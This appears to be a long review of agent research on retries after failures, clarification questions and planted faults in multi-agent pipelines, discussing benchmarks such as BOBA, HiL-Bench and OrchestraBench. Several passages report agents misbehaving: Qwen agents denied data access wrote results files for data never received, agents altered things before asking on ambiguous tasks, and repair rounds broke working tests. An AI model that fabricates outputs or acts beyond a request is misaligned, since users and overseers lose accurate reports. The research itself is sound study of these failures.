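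Errors in the context can cause more errors, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls self-conditioning. The paper reports that Gemma 3 12B kept going longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its own mistakes. This worked because the task didn't depend on earlier turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same research found that larger models are no less prone to self-conditioning, but that letting a model reason before it answers removes the effect. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for current reasoning models than for the models that first showed it.

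After a failed tool call, removing the failure from context doesn't seem to help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters at identical points of failure. In one comparison, each model received the same note about the error and what to do next, with the failed call either kept in its history or removed. Removing the call lowered the share of correct next actions by 3.8 percentage points in the smaller models and 1.9 in the larger ones. Woo and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences this small as equivalent performance. The note still described the failure after the call was removed, and the comparison measured only the next action, not whether the model finished the task. Even so, if keeping the failed call in context did much harm, removing it should have improved the results.

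On long tasks, an agent's files matter for recovery as well as its conversation. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 was stuck on an engineering assignment and resumed each from identical copies of its context and files. The agent recovered in 8% of the runs when it simply continued, and in 30% when it could rewind both its context and its files to an earlier point while keeping a summary of what had gone wrong. Each run had already failed the same check five times in a row while continuing, so the sample favours any change of approach, and the gap might be smaller after a first failure.

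Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on their full set of 82 assignments.

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewind the context and files, and keep a summary | 87.8% |
| Same, but leave the context as it is | 65.9% |
| Same, but leave the files as they are | 43.9% |
| Same, but keep no summary | 51.2% |

Performance fell 22 points when the files were restored but the failed attempt stayed in context. The failed attempt may have contaminated the retry, but the drop could also come from the context describing edits that no longer exist. Rewinding the context but not the files creates the opposite mismatch, because the files still contain changes missing from the context, and this did worse than never rewinding. The table shows that context and files should agree, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping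 a failed attempt in context.

Starting over completely can also throw away good work. On a separate set of command-line tasks, Zhuang and colleagues found that resetting everything and keeping only lessons from earlier attempts succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 78.7% for continuing. In one task, an agent restarted 26 times. Each restart restored the test files that an earlier attempt had overwritten but discarded finished repairs to the software. No attempt met every requirement.

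### A bare rejection and a named fault

Coding agents can also be used to test what feedback contributes. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 real projects. The agent handles each request in a new conversation, working on the code left by the previous request. Hidden tests grade every submission, but the agent isn't told the result. The code is therefore the artifact, and the agent in each new conversation is a receiver with no memory of how the code was written.

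In a variant of the benchmark, a request that leaves a test failing triggers one repair round before the next request begins. The repair also happens in a new conversation, where the agent gets the current code, the specification of the latest request and a message that external verification failed. Cuadron and Gupta then restored the code at each of these points and compared this bare rejection with a message that also listed the failing tests. They have complete results for two models.

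| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Repair points, the same for every row | 517 | 1,155 |
| Repaired after one bare rejection | 16.8% | 12.6% |
| Repaired within four bare rejections | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| Repaired after one message naming the tests | 44.5% | 37.1% |
| Repair rounds that broke a working test, bare rejection | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| Repair rounds that broke a working test, tests named | 12.0% | 12.6% |

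Both messages follow the same failures, so neither difficulty nor context can explain the difference. For Claude Opus 5.5, naming the tests raised retry success by 27.7 points (95% interval 18.5 to 37.3). One attempt with the tests named repaired more failures than four attempts without them.

The 517 repair points may count the same fault several times, because a fault that survives one repair round can cause another round after the next request. The specification in the repair round describes only the latest request, while the failing test may belong to an earlier one. In that case the test's name may be the agent's only clue to where the fault is, which probably explains some of the benefit.

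The bare rejection looks much better with a different denominator. Cuadron and Gupta also counted individual tests that had just begun to fail. After the next request, 60% of these passed again if Claude Opus 5.5 had received the bare rejection, and 30% if it had received no message. This count leaves out old faults, and a single repair can fix many tests at once. Both the 60% and the 16.8% are correct, but only the 16.8% is close to retry success as defined here.

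Cuadron and Gupta also sent the same messages within one continuing conversation, using a different set of failures. Naming the tests raised repairs from 30.0% to 46.4% for GPT-5.6 and from 29.5% to 46.8% for Kimi K3. In new conversations, the rates with named tests were 28.2% and 32.5%. These figures can't show whether keeping the context helps, because the two sets of failures are different. In a more direct test, the agent received none of these messages and took up the next request with the broken code still in place, in either the same conversation or a new one. Starting a new conversation didn't help any of the three models tested.

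Repeated rejections in the continuing conversation provide the independent test that Yang's model lacked. In that model, every retry after a failure has the same chance of success. GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its mistakes in the first round, so a constant rate would give

1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

after eight rounds. It reached 53.9%. Of the mistakes still unrepaired, it fixed about 12% in the second round and 2% in the eighth. Kimi K3 reached 58.7%, where a constant rate predicts 95%. The decline is what one would expect if the easier repairs come first, though contamination that builds up with each round could produce it too. The failures were also expensive. GPT-5.6 typically made 16.5 model calls to repair a mistake and 78 on a mistake it never repaired.

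### What a retry can damage

Cuadron and Gupta measured the breakage rate by randomly rejecting correct submissions in 100 of the chains, with a probability of 10% or 50%. The table shows how often the agent broke working code after these false alarms.

| Model and chance of a false alarm | Same conversation | New conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 10% | 2.0% of 147 | 7.0% of 142 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 10% | 3.8% of 157 | 3.5% of 143 |
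| GPT-6 Astra, 50% | 1.6% of 771 | 4.0% of 719 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 10% | not tested | 9.5% of 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 50% | not tested | 4.5% of 769 |

In two of the three direct comparisons, the agent did more damage in a new conversation. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that an agent told to fix unfamiliar code has to work out what the code was meant to do. A clean context may therefore be a disadvantage. The true breakage rate is uncertain, because the 9.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 represents only about 16 cases and there is no obvious reason for it to be twice the rate seen when false alarms were more common.

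Small breakage rates add up over a chain of 20 requests. When all feedback was correct, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 76% of these chains with every test passing, compared with 69% without feedback. When half of its correct submissions were also rejected, it finished 67%, so the false alarms cancelled the benefit. A false alarm rate that high is realistic when another model checks the work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review finished code, the three strictest rejected between 41% and 58% of correct implementations.

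Real alarms also led to damage, because repair rounds on faulty code sometimes broke a test that had been passing. The earlier table shows that this happened more often when the message named the failing tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, naming them still produced more repairs per damaging round, with about 230 repairs and 62 damaging rounds, compared with 87 repairs and 37 damaging rounds for the bare rejection. The breakage rate doesn't include this damage because it counts only false alarms.

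Outside a code repository, a retry may be the wrong response. Woo and colleagues distinguish temporary errors, which justify repeating the call, from errors that need a corrected call and errors the agent can't fix. In a small test with two Qwen models, a data service refused access. When given a note to stop and inform the user, the agents reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, they kept sending requests, and in five of 12 runs they wrote a results file for data they had never received. Retrying after a temporary error can also do harm if the first call went through. For example, repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

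### What to report with retry success

A benchmark should identify what triggered each retry. Hidden tests trigger retries only on real faults, while a model acting as reviewer will also trigger them on sound work and miss some faults. Retries on sound work should count toward the false alarm and breakage rates, not retry success.

The report should also list separately the conversation, files and any summary that the new attempt inherited, and give the exact feedback. If it attributes failures to the old context, it needs retries from a fresh context on the same failed items as a control. It should give results for each attempt and the number of items still unresolved at that point, because a total after eight attempts doesn't show how little the later ones achieved. It should count damage after every retry, whether or not the original alarm was justified, including effects outside the artifact,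 such as a duplicate payment.

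## Whether the receiver asks when it should

Retrying can't supply information the pipeline never had. If a user wants one of Alice's emails forwarded and two fit the description, running the step again only produces another guess. The receiver has to ask someone, and it can ask too rarely or too often.

### Questions between agents

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each message between agents and can ask a question about it before the receiver reads it. To design it, they had annotators go through 824 execution logs message by message and sort the faults into four types.

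| Fault type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | A student reads a third of a 120-page book, then a quarter of the remainder. An agent takes a quarter of the whole book and passes on "50 pages left" instead of 60. |
| Data gap | 29.1% | A plan for a piece of code doesn't cover empty input, which would crash it. |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | In a problem about two people and two rounds of an egg hunt, an agent drops the round numbers from its symbols and subtracts 20 from the wrong person's total. |
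| Capability gap | 6.8% | An agent in the role of an economist gets a question about a tree's growth and answers "2 years" instead of calculating the growth in metres. |

The shares add up to 100%, so they measure each category's portion of the annotated faults, not how often handoffs go wrong. They also can't support the paper's claim that these faults account for most failures.

At each handoff, AgentAsk receives the task, the message, the identities of the sender and receiver, and their recent exchange. It decides whether to ask by choosing one of the fault types or "none". If it chooses a fault, it also picks an agent to question and writes one short question. The reply then goes to the receiver.

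Training had two stages. A stronger model first labelled logged handoffs with a fault type, an agent to ask and a question, and Qwen-3-4B learned to imitate those labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusted its behaviour with a reward at each handoff:

- +1 if it asks and nothing needs clarifying afterwards
- −1 if it asks and something still needs clarifying
- 0 if it doesn't ask.

Smaller terms penalize questions asked in quick succession and reward correct formatting. A final reward for solving the task gains weight during training. As written, the first rule also gives +1 for a question about a sound message, because nothing needs clarifying afterwards. The paper's measure of resolved questions, the share after which no further question was necessary, has the same problem. It ranges from 82.5% for data gaps to 49.5% for capability gaps, but it doesn't measure clarification precision,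 because an unnecessary question can count as resolved.

Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics, general-knowledge and coding problems rose by 3.3 to 3.5 points. With GPT-5 asking the questions instead, it rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points, which is the source of the abstract's "up to 4.69%". In the three systems with a cost breakdown, AgentAsk added 3% to 10% to the cost and 3% to 19% to the running time. The increase in running time exceeded 10% in five of the 15 combinations of system and benchmark, although the abstract says both increases stay below 10%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from reinforcement learning, since imitation training alone raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points in those three systems.

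It is less clear that asking caused the gain. In the book example, AgentAsk asks whether the quarter is a quarter of the remainder rather than of the whole book. The original problem already answers this, so the question works as a correction. A module that pointed out the sender's mistake might do as well, but Lin and colleagues don't test one.

### Faulty requests from users

If the user's own request has a gap, one agent can't fill it by asking another. In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such gaps when they can question a simulated user over several turns. They started with tasks that at least two of three models had solved, then planted one of four kinds of fault in each request. Some tasks involved operating systems and databases, which an agent can inspect, and others involved outside services that it can reach only through their interfaces.

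The main score is the relative drop in success,

1 − success with the faulty request / success with the original request.

GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 91.0% to 46.3% on system and database tasks with parameter faults, a relative drop of 49%. The table gives averages over seven models. Its last column shows the clarification gain, which is the change in success when agents are allowed to ask questions.

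| Fault in the request | Drop, systems and databases | Drop, outside services | Gain from asking, systems and databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention: the goal is unclear or altered | 44% | 18% | 8.9 points |
| Premise: the request assumes something false | 41% | 34% | 8.4 points |
| Parameter: a value is missing or wrong | 50% | 20% | 19.8 points |
| Expression: the wording is ambiguous | 46% | 13% | 14.8 points |

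Asking helped most when the user could supply a specific value. When agents used outside services, asking lowered success, by 25.1 points for ambiguous wording. Bao and colleagues trace part of this to agents that stopped formatting their tool calls correctly once they could converse. Other agents mistook technical errors for unclear requests and gave up.

GPT-5.2's gains from asking questions are doubtful. On parameter faults, it succeeded 45.5% of the time with questions, but its success rate without them is 46.3% in one table and 22.0% in another. Asking therefore either raised its success rate by 23.6 points or did not raise it. The second table's percentages would fit a sample of 123 tasks, which may explain the difference. Leaving GPT-5.2 out lowers the average gain for parameter faults only slightly, to 19.1 points.

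Bao and colleagues also report a safe action rate, the share of tasks with high-risk tools in which the agent used none of those tools before asking an effective question. The rate was nearly 60% for intention faults but about 29% for premise and parameter faults. But an agent that asked before every action would score 100%, and the experiment never let agents ask about a clear request. The experiment therefore measures the harm from asking too little, but not how often agents ask needless questions.

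### Precision and recall of questions

Clarification precision, the share of questions that were needed, exposes an agent that asks too much. Exposing one that asks too little takes a second measure:

clarification recall = gaps that a question addressed / all gaps that needed one.

Of the 2026 benchmarks, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* measures both most directly. Its 300 programming and database tasks contain 1,131 blockers, each a missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information, and its simulated colleague answers only questions that target one of them. The benchmark combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a score called Ask-F1:

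Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Measuring only precision favors an agent that asks about one real blocker and then stops. On a task with four blockers, that agent has a precision of 100% but a recall of 25% and an Ask-F1 of 40%, and it fails the task because it needs all four answers. If only recall is measured, an agent can score well by asking many questions. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers four of five blockers has a recall of 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

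| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks solved within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 30% | 21% |

GLM-5.1 had less than half the precision of GPT-5.3-Codex but solved about five times as many tasks. Missing answers were a large part of the difficulty for all of these models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved 91% of the database tasks when it had every answer from the start and 39% when it had to ask.

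Newer models do much better. The current leaderboard from Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark, lists scores of 79.7 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.9 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 65.3 for GPT-6 Astra. These are probably percentages of tasks solved, since the older models' entries match that metric. They therefore don't measure whether the newer models also ask fewer needless questions.

Every *HiL-Bench* task has blockers, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent interrupts someone over a request that is already clear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) mixes 45 ambiguous office tasks with 156 clear ones. Its instructions are to ask if a request is ambiguous, but agents changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. The rate was 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The remaining 61.2% of runs can't all be counted as good questions, because they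 include any runs where the agent did nothing.

Asking rates on unclear requests don't measure whether an agent also asks unnecessary questions. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, also scores whether they recognize requests that need no question. In its results, methods with similar asking rates could differ substantially on a score combining both abilities.

### When a question was needed

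Both measures depend on which questions were needed. A question was needed if the work would probably have turned out worse without the answer, but each run shows only the outcome with the answer or the outcome without it. Benchmarks have three ways to fill in the missing outcome.

The simplest way to test whether a question is needed is to plant a gap. The experimenter removes or blurs a piece of information and counts a question as needed if it targets that piece. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but an agent may be able to infer the missing piece, which makes the question needless, or it may find a real gap that nobody planted and get no credit. *HiL-Bench* guards against the first problem by rejecting gaps that a common default value could fill, such as a standard network port.

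Paired runs come closest to the counterfactual, because the agent does the same task with and without the answer. *HiL-Bench* keeps a task only if reference models succeed in at most 5% of attempts without the answers and at least one model gets close to 90% with them. That check withholds all the answers at once, so a task with four blockers could pass even if the answer to one were easy to guess. Human reviewers therefore have to judge each blocker separately.

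Labelling a single question with paired runs takes many repetitions. Suppose a task succeeds in 60% of runs with the answer and 40% without it. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a true benefit of 20 points could easily look like none. Reducing the error to 5 points takes about 190 runs of each kind. Paired runs are therefore better suited to estimating averages over many tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) used matched runs with full information to estimate how much answers would help. For unclear goals, the estimated gain in success was 15.3 points. For unclear constraints, completion rose by only 1.2 points, but compliance with the constraints rose by 4.5 points. A benchmark that scored only completion would label most questions about constraints as needless.

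Human reviewers can identify cases where an agent should have asked a question but succeeded without asking. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for a user whose surroundings they see in video frames. Reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them (88%), the agent chose the right item while at least two items still fitted the request. The agent had received a clarifying answer first in only three of the 78 runs. Scoring by final outcome would count all 78 as correct, and a single paired run would also have shown no benefit from asking in the 69 lucky ones. However, human review takes time and requires a rule for borderline cases.

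Requests for confirmation are one such case. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) classified 609 questions from agents serving simulated users with different habits. Of these, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Precision is therefore 24% if only missing information counts as a need. But on tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to confirm it, and in 16% of cases where the user had told them to go ahead. A confirmation adds no information about the task, but skipping it would have gone against the instructions of users who wanted to review the action. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide whether permission counts as a need before they can report precision.

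### The price of a question

Even with perfect labels, the best balance between precision and recall depends on what questions and faults cost. Let *q* be the probability that a handoff is faulty, *k* the cost of asking, *L* the loss from an undetected fault, and *s* the chance that a question about a faulty handoff leads to a repair. Asking costs *k* every time and saves *L* with probability *qs*, so it pays if

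*q* > *k*/(*sL*).

Take 1,000 handoffs in which the receiver can estimate the risk correctly. The numbers are invented.

| Risk of a fault | Handoffs | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 |
| 10% | 250 | 25 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | 35 |

If four in five questions about faulty handoffs lead to a repair (*s* = 0.8), the best policy for each set of losses, in minutes of someone's time, is as follows. A question counts as needed here if the handoff was faulty.

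| Cost of a question | Loss from a fault | Ask above a risk of | Questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.25% | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 6.25% | 400 | 23% | 88% |
| 20 | 100 | 25% | 150 | 43% | 64% |
| 20 | 500 | 5% | 400 | 23% | 88% |

When a question takes one minute, the receiver should ask about everything, although nine in ten questions will be needless. When a question takes 20 minutes, it should not ask about more than a third of the faults, unless each fault does five times as much damage. Ask-F1 is highest, at 52%, for the policy with 150 questions, regardless of how long a question takes or how much damage a fault does. A receiver that asks 400 questions gets a lower Ask-F1 even when its policy has the smallest combined loss from questions and faults.

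Training an agent to ask also sets a threshold for how likely a question must be to help before it is worth asking, whether or not anyone chose that threshold with users in mind. In a separate experiment, *HiL-Bench* trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker and −0.1 for each that didn't. With those two rewards alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of hitting a blocker is above 25%. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, each new one is then worth 0.55 in total, and the threshold falls to about 15%. Training raised both precision and recall, but that doesn't establish that a 15% threshold suits a user who dislikes interruptions.

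The timing of a question also matters, because a late answer may force an agent to redo work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, respectively. Some gaps appear only during the work, so asking everything at the start wouldn't solve this. In *HiL-Bench*'s database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the request.

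### Who can answer

Asking another agent usually takes less time than asking a person. If asking the agent takes one minute and asking the user takes 20, the table suggests asking the agent about every handoff and the user only when the risk is above 25%. This comparison assumes that both can answer, but often only one can.

The upstream agent is the right one to ask about its own work, such as which unit a number is in, what a symbol stands for or which other queries it considered. Only the user knows which of Alice's emails to forward, or whether a question about a film's composer refers to Zimmer or Howard. If the receiver asks the upstream agent about the user's intention, *s* is close to zero and the threshold *k*/(*sL*) rises above 100%, so no amount of doubt justifies asking. The upstream agent may still reply with a guess, which the receiver could mistake for confirmation.

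Users can't answer every question an agent asks. In one example from *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent could have found the available year by looking at the site. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) made an agent ask ten questions before writing each database query. On average, 4.8 of them matched a real ambiguity, 2.9 were about something unimportant and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. When the agent asked only two questions, most matched a real ambiguity. Requiring more questions improved the queries, but with diminishing returns.

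A benchmark can separate these cases by recording whom the receiver asked and whether that person or agent had the answer. AgentAsk's tree example shows why recording the fault type alone isn't enough. A 100-metre tree grows 10% a year for two years, the question is "how long" it has grown, and the expected answer is 21 metres. The economist agent's answer, "2 years", is a fair literal reading, so the fault may be the user's wording rather than the agent's ability. AgentAsk passed the problem to another agent, which calculated the 21 metres, but neither agent had the information to determine which answer the user wanted.

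## Which planted faults are repaired and how far they spread

In fault injection, the experimenter chooses the fault and where to plant it, so neither has to be worked out from logs, as AgentAsk's annotators had to do. The usual design runs a task normally, runs it again with one error planted at a known point, and follows the error through the later stages. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), for example, plants a wrong argument that still fits the format a tool expects and compares the result with a clean run. Without the clean run, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the fault from failures that would have happened anyway.

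For decades, engineers have tested hardware and networked software by planting faults in them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced AutoInject, an early version of this method for teams of language models. AutoInject rewrites a chosen share of one agent's messages and, by default, puts errors into 20% of the lines in each rewritten message.

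### Five faults in an arithmetic chain

*OrchestraBench* plants faults by changing the prompt in a chain of calculations, where each stage uses an earlier stage's result. A single Claude agent performs every stage, so the experiment simulates handoffs between agents. A run succeeds only if the final number is exactly right.

Two of the five faults are a failed tool call and ambiguous delegation, which leaves it unclear which operation the agent should perform. The other three are hidden faults, which raise no error message: wrong material in the context, conflicting results from earlier stages, and an action taken too early. The benchmark's developers also restated the same calculation as a loan application that passes through four office roles, and repeated the arithmetic version with two other Claude models. Each figure is the share of 30 runs that ended in the right answer.

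| Planted fault | Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic | Sonnet 4.6, loan approval | Opus 4.8, arithmetic | Haiku 4.5, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fault | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous delegation | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Context pollution | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Premature action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the tool failed, Claude did the calculation by hand. When the instruction was ambiguous, Sonnet guessed the intended operation about a third of the time. Sonnet never recovered from a hidden fault. Among the other models, only Opus recovered at all, in 3 of 30 runs with conflicting outputs. A model with no recoveries in 30 runs could still have a true recovery rate of up to about 11%.

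The paper suggests that the business roles helped Claude interpret the ambiguous instruction, but chance could easily explain the difference between 12 successes and 9. The fall from 30 to 21 recoveries from tool faults is too large to attribute to chance. Rewording the task therefore changed how often Claude repaired even the easiest fault, although the order of the fault types stayed much the same.

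Retrying didn't repair the hidden faults. The fault was still in the prompt, so each new attempt reproduced the error and only delayed its detection. The retries failed because of this faulty input, not because the task was hard or the context was full of failed attempts.

### Cascade radius

In a second experiment, *OrchestraBench* measured cascade radius, the number of downstream stages that one fault corrupts. It planted one error near the start of chains with three to seven stages, using Sonnet 4.6. Tool faults never spread. The table gives the mean radius for the other four fault types combined (120 runs at each depth) and for ambiguous delegation alone. In a chain of *d* stages, a fault could corrupt at most *d* − 2 stages, apparently because it enters at the second. Dividing the radius by *d* − 2 gives the share of exposed stages that the fault reached.

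| Stages in the chain | Stages exposed | Mean radius, four faults | Share of exposed stages | Mean radius, ambiguous delegation | Share of exposed stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.93 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 | 0.93 | 3.7 | 0.74 |

The mean radius for the four faults, meaning the number of stages an error corrupts, grows fivefold as the chain gets longer. The share of stages corrupted stays between 0.91 and 0.93, so the radius grows because there are more stages to corrupt, not because each link passes on more of the error.

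According to the paper, this growth is partly built in. Each stage calculates with the value it receives, so a wrong value makes every later result wrong unless a stage corrects it. The three hidden faults, which make up three-quarters of the runs, corrupted every exposed stage at every depth, so the combined share could not have fallen below 0.75.

Only ambiguous delegation left room for a different result, and it shows where the corrections took place. Suppose each exposed stage had an independent 30% chance of putting the chain right. In a chain of seven stages, the expected radius would be

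0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ = 1.9.

The observed radius was 3.7. Claude evidently either resolved the ambiguity immediately or never did, and later stages did almost nothing to repair a wrong guess. The first experiment, in which two stages were exposed, fits this too. The mean radius for every fault was twice its failure rate. For ambiguous delegation, for example, the failure rate was 0.70 and the mean radius was 1.40. Cascade radius therefore gave no information beyond the final score. It would be more informative in a pipeline where some later stages can correct an error and others can't.

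### Why a plausible wrong number gets through

Suppose a stage has to add 5 to the value it receives. The value should be 42, but an earlier fault has changed it to 47. The stage correctly adds 5 and returns 52, because nothing about 47 shows that it is wrong. However capable its model is, a receiver can't detect a plausible wrong value without the original inputs, a second source or a rule that the value breaks.

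A further test in *OrchestraBench* supports this explanation. When Claude received the correct upstream value and permission to fix anything that disagreed with that value, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool faults. In 24 paired runs with the same permission but without the correct value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as with no special policy. The zeros in the first table therefore reflect the information available to Claude at least as much as its ability to find errors.

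Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found the same dependence on outside evidence in systems of separate agents. They interfered with messages during 100 tasks involving websites, software and office work. They checked that each fault arrived, and excluded 318 of the 16,200 planned faults because the run ended before reaching the targeted message.

In one set of website tasks, researchers deleted an observation before it reached the agents. The agents were still browsing, so they sometimes retrieved another table from the site. Of 110 runs with one model in two of the layouts, 82 included a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

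Fetching evidence again helps only if the fault hasn't reached the new copy. Zhou and colleagues added a protection that rejects evidence violating the task's requirements and fetches a replacement. When only the first delivery was corrupt, all 18 runs in a sequential chain failed without the protection and all 18 succeeded with it. When the replacement had the same fault, all 18 failed even with the protection.

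Faults also differ in how often they cause silent failures, in which the run continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 76% of those caused by a message with missing content were silent, compared with none of those caused by the final evidence message never arriving. However, Zhou and colleagues required the expected evidence as well as the right answer on some tasks, so a run with a correct answer could count as a silent failure.

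The opposite mismatch occurred when an extra path carried an intact copy of the evidence to the final agent. In one test with this layout, final accuracy was 100%, even though agents in 97.2% of the runs had accepted wrong evidence along the way.

### Natural errors in a planner, executor and critic

Receivers that also see the original question can catch a plausible mistake. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often they do, using errors the models made themselves. A planner answers a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it again after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic gives the final answer after seeing both. Barrak counts a repair when an agent corrects the previous agent's wrong answer, and a harm when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

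Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model on 127 programming questions from PythonIO, 283 logic questions from LogiQA and 263 exam questions from AGIEval. These models are now old, and Barrak calls the Claude model 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 4 in others. As a planner on AGIEval, GPT-4o got 40.5% of its answers wrong, compared with 13.4% for Claude and 7.4% for Gemini.

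| Model and role | Repair rate as published | Harm rate as published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini, critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude, executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude, critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o, executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o, critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The repair rates look very low, but their denominator appears to be all questions, not the wrong answers that needed repair. Claude was the executor in three combinations, which makes 789 AGIEval questions, and 10.01% of 789 is 79. All twelve percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of AGIEval questions in this way. The resulting counts can be followed through the pipeline:

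| | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Harmed | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executors | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) | 287 |
| Critics | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) | 228 |

The eight published AGIEval accuracies imply exactly 228 wrong answers, the same as the final figure, which is strong evidence that this reading is right. Each stage repaired about a quarter of the wrong answers it received, and together the two stages reduced the number of wrong answers by 40%.

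The choice of denominator also affects how the models compare. If each planner made the same number of errors in every combination it led, the Claude executors received about 161 wrong answers and repaired 49% of them, the GPT-4o executors received about 142 and repaired 8%, and the Gemini executors received about 74 and repaired 14%. About half of those 74 came from Gemini itself, on questions it had just failed to solve. Barrak concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector, but it had fewer and probably harder errors to correct.

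*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites the study as showing that downstream agents correct "only a small fraction of upstream errors". That summary would be fair if the rates in the published table, 1% to 10%, were shares of upstream errors. The counts above give a repair rate of 27% at each stage, which is much higher but still leaves most errors in place.

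Barrak also credits structured handoffs with raising accuracy by up to 36 points over a simpler pipeline. The largest gain came with three copies of Claude on PythonIO, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. But as planner in the structured pipelines, Claude already answered 96% of the PythonIO questions correctly before any handoff, compared with 54% when it answered alone under the baseline prompt. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the structured pipeline obtained the first answer rather than from the handoffs.

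### Fifteen faults in three systems

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted a wider range of faults in existing multi-agent systems by changing agents' instructions, rewriting agents' outputs before delivery, or altering where messages went. The 15 fault types include invented facts, wrong tool arguments, lost memory and endlessly repeated messages. The systems were MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of roles; Table-Critic, in which a judge can send answers about tables back for correction; and Camel, a pair of agents that shops on a simulated website.

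Their main measure is

robustness score = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it.

This keeps Camel's ordinary failures out of the denominator, which matters because Camel completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks with no fault planted. However, Jia and colleagues ran each task once, and an agent that succeeds on one run may fail the next by chance, so even a harmless fault could score below 100%.

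| Planted fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| A plan that can't be carried out | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | Table-Critic | 79% | 91% |
| Judge told to trust the answer, with errors added | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |

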